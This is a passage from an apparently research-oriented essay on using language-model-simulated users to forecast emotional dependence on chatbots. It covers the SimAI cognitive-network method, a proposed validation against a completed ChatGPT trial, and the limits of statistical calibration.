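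### Stating the psychology in advance

Another proposal is to specify what drives the simulated person instead of leaving it to the model. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) represent each person as a network of triggers, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and physical sensations, with arrows for what causes or reinforces what. A network for Dana might contain the loop

lonely evening → writes to the assistant → goes to bed late → too tired to see friends → lonely evening

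The system has two models. The Observer draws the network from a description of the person, and the Actor uses the network to play that person. Some links start out hidden, meaning the person doesn't yet recognize or mention them, but a conversation can bring them out. For example, Dana might not notice at first that she keeps cancelling plans because of her late chats.

The researchers train the Actor by having it talk to a simulated therapist several times. The Observer tries to reconstruct the network from each transcript, and training favours the conversations where it does this best. The networks come from 516 published psychotherapy cases, expanded to 3,096 profiles.

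Thirty mental health professionals and trainees each wrote a patient profile and interviewed four simulators of that patient for 15 minutes each. SimAI averaged highest for authenticity, at 4.60 out of 5, but scored 3.87 for staying in role, compared with 4.47 for the best of the others. Li and colleagues suggest that more varied behaviour can look less consistent. Part of the benefit seems to come from the network itself. In a separate test judged by GPT-5, adding a network written by GPT-5 raised realism from 3.6 to 3.9 without any special training, and the full system reached 4.4.

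Simulating different versions of a person helps prediction only if those versions occur about as often as they would in reality. SimAI can turn a short profile into many plausible versions of Dana, but forecasting dependence requires knowing how many of them become dependent. A link between loneliness and late chats isn't enough to estimate this, because the estimate also depends on how strong the effect is and how many weeks it takes.

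An explicit network lets readers see and dispute the assumption that chatting displaces friends, and lets researchers remove that link and rerun the simulation. Giving Dana the same network with every assistant might also reduce unintended changes in who she is, although nobody seems to have tested this. Li and colleagues acknowledge that recovering the network from a conversation shows only that the Actor followed it, not that real minds work that way. They call for validation against data collected from the same people over time.

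### A test that could settle the question

Researchers could run such a validation with a completed human trial. The four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues is a good candidate because it measured emotional dependence in 981 people.

1. Divide the participants at random into two halves, one for adjusting the forecasts and one for the final comparison.
2. Build a simulated user for each participant from information collected before the first conversation. Make one version from demographics and another from everything available.
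3. Give each simulated user the same chatbot, type of conversation and schedule as the real person, and run 0, 7, 14 and 28 days. With 0 days, the model answers the final questionnaire directly from the persona.
4. Use the first half to learn how the simulated scores relate to real scores on day 28. Publish the predictions for the second half before anyone compares them with the results.
5. Compare them with simple statistical forecasts made from the same starting information.

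The comparison needs a zero-day version, with a persona but no simulated conversations. If it predicts dependence as well as the 28-day version, the predictive accuracy comes from the persona and the simulated month adds nothing. The simulation also needs the trial's original chatbot, since a newer one could affect people differently. A published trial may be described in the model's training data, so it would be safer to use an unpublished trial or a model trained before publication.

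Simple forecasts could be hard for simulators to beat. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people in this trial who initially trusted the chatbot more and felt more socially attracted to it later became more dependent. A forecast could combine people's answers about trust and attraction in a weighted sum, as long as they gave them before the first conversation. In the interview study by Park and colleagues, a simple statistical model predicted 72.6% of survey answers, compared with 69.4% for simulations based on interviews. Such a model needs other people's results as training data, so a simulator could still be useful for a new assistant that nobody has tried.

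Suppose the statistical forecast is wrong by 10 points on average. Several results are possible:

| Simulator's error after 0, 7 and 28 days | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 9.5, 9.0, 8.0 | Longer simulations predict better |
| 9.0, 9.0, 9.0 | The simulated days add nothing |
| 9.5, 8.5, 11.0 | A week helps, but errors then outweigh the gain |
| 13.0, 12.0, 11.0 | Length helps, but the simple forecast is still better |

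The trial is large enough to distinguish these. If the difference between two forecasts' errors has a standard deviation of 8 points across people, the 95% margin of error for the average difference with 490 people is 1.96 × 8 / √490, or about 0.7 points.

Researchers could also vary the amount of real history by giving the simulator some of a participant's actual conversations. However, adding week 2 to week 1 also brings the last real information closer to the outcome. Comparing week 2 alone with weeks 1 and 2 together would be fairer, since both end on the same day. The real participants' records would also reveal when the simulator has unintentionally begun simulating a different person, such as when the simulated Dana reports no close friends but the real Dana listed four at the start.

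A test of longer histories should include people's own judgment of their dependence and whether they keep using the chatbot by choice, not only questionnaire scores. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' views of their own dependence did not match existing scales well. Those who considered themselves dependent gave a median rating of only 2.5 out of 5 to the statement that they always need AI chatbots to be available, compared with 1 for the others. Time spent was also a poor guide to who considered themselves dependent. A simulator could therefore predict a questionnaire score accurately and still fail to identify who feels dependent.

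*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if a simulator matches human results in one setting, it may still make systematic errors in the next. The paper cites a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Such a simulator could easily show a warm chatbot harming wellbeing when the human trial found no detectable difference.

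When firm conclusions are needed, they recommend statistical calibration, which means collecting some human data each time and correcting for the measured error. In the simplest case, suppose the people in a small trial average 31 on dependence and their simulated versions average 40, an overestimate of 9. If simulated versions of 2,000 similar people average 42, the corrected estimate is 33. This corrects the average but does not identify which of the 2,000 will become dependent.

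Forecasts for a whole year would need other data, and the Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues could provide a first test. The time between its two rounds varied across people (standard deviation 88 days), so each forecast should be for the date of that person's second survey. Zhang and colleagues recorded people who had stopped using chatbots as having zero use, so a simulator could also be scored on predicting who will stop. To make that prediction, it would have to let simulated users choose when to write and whether to stop.
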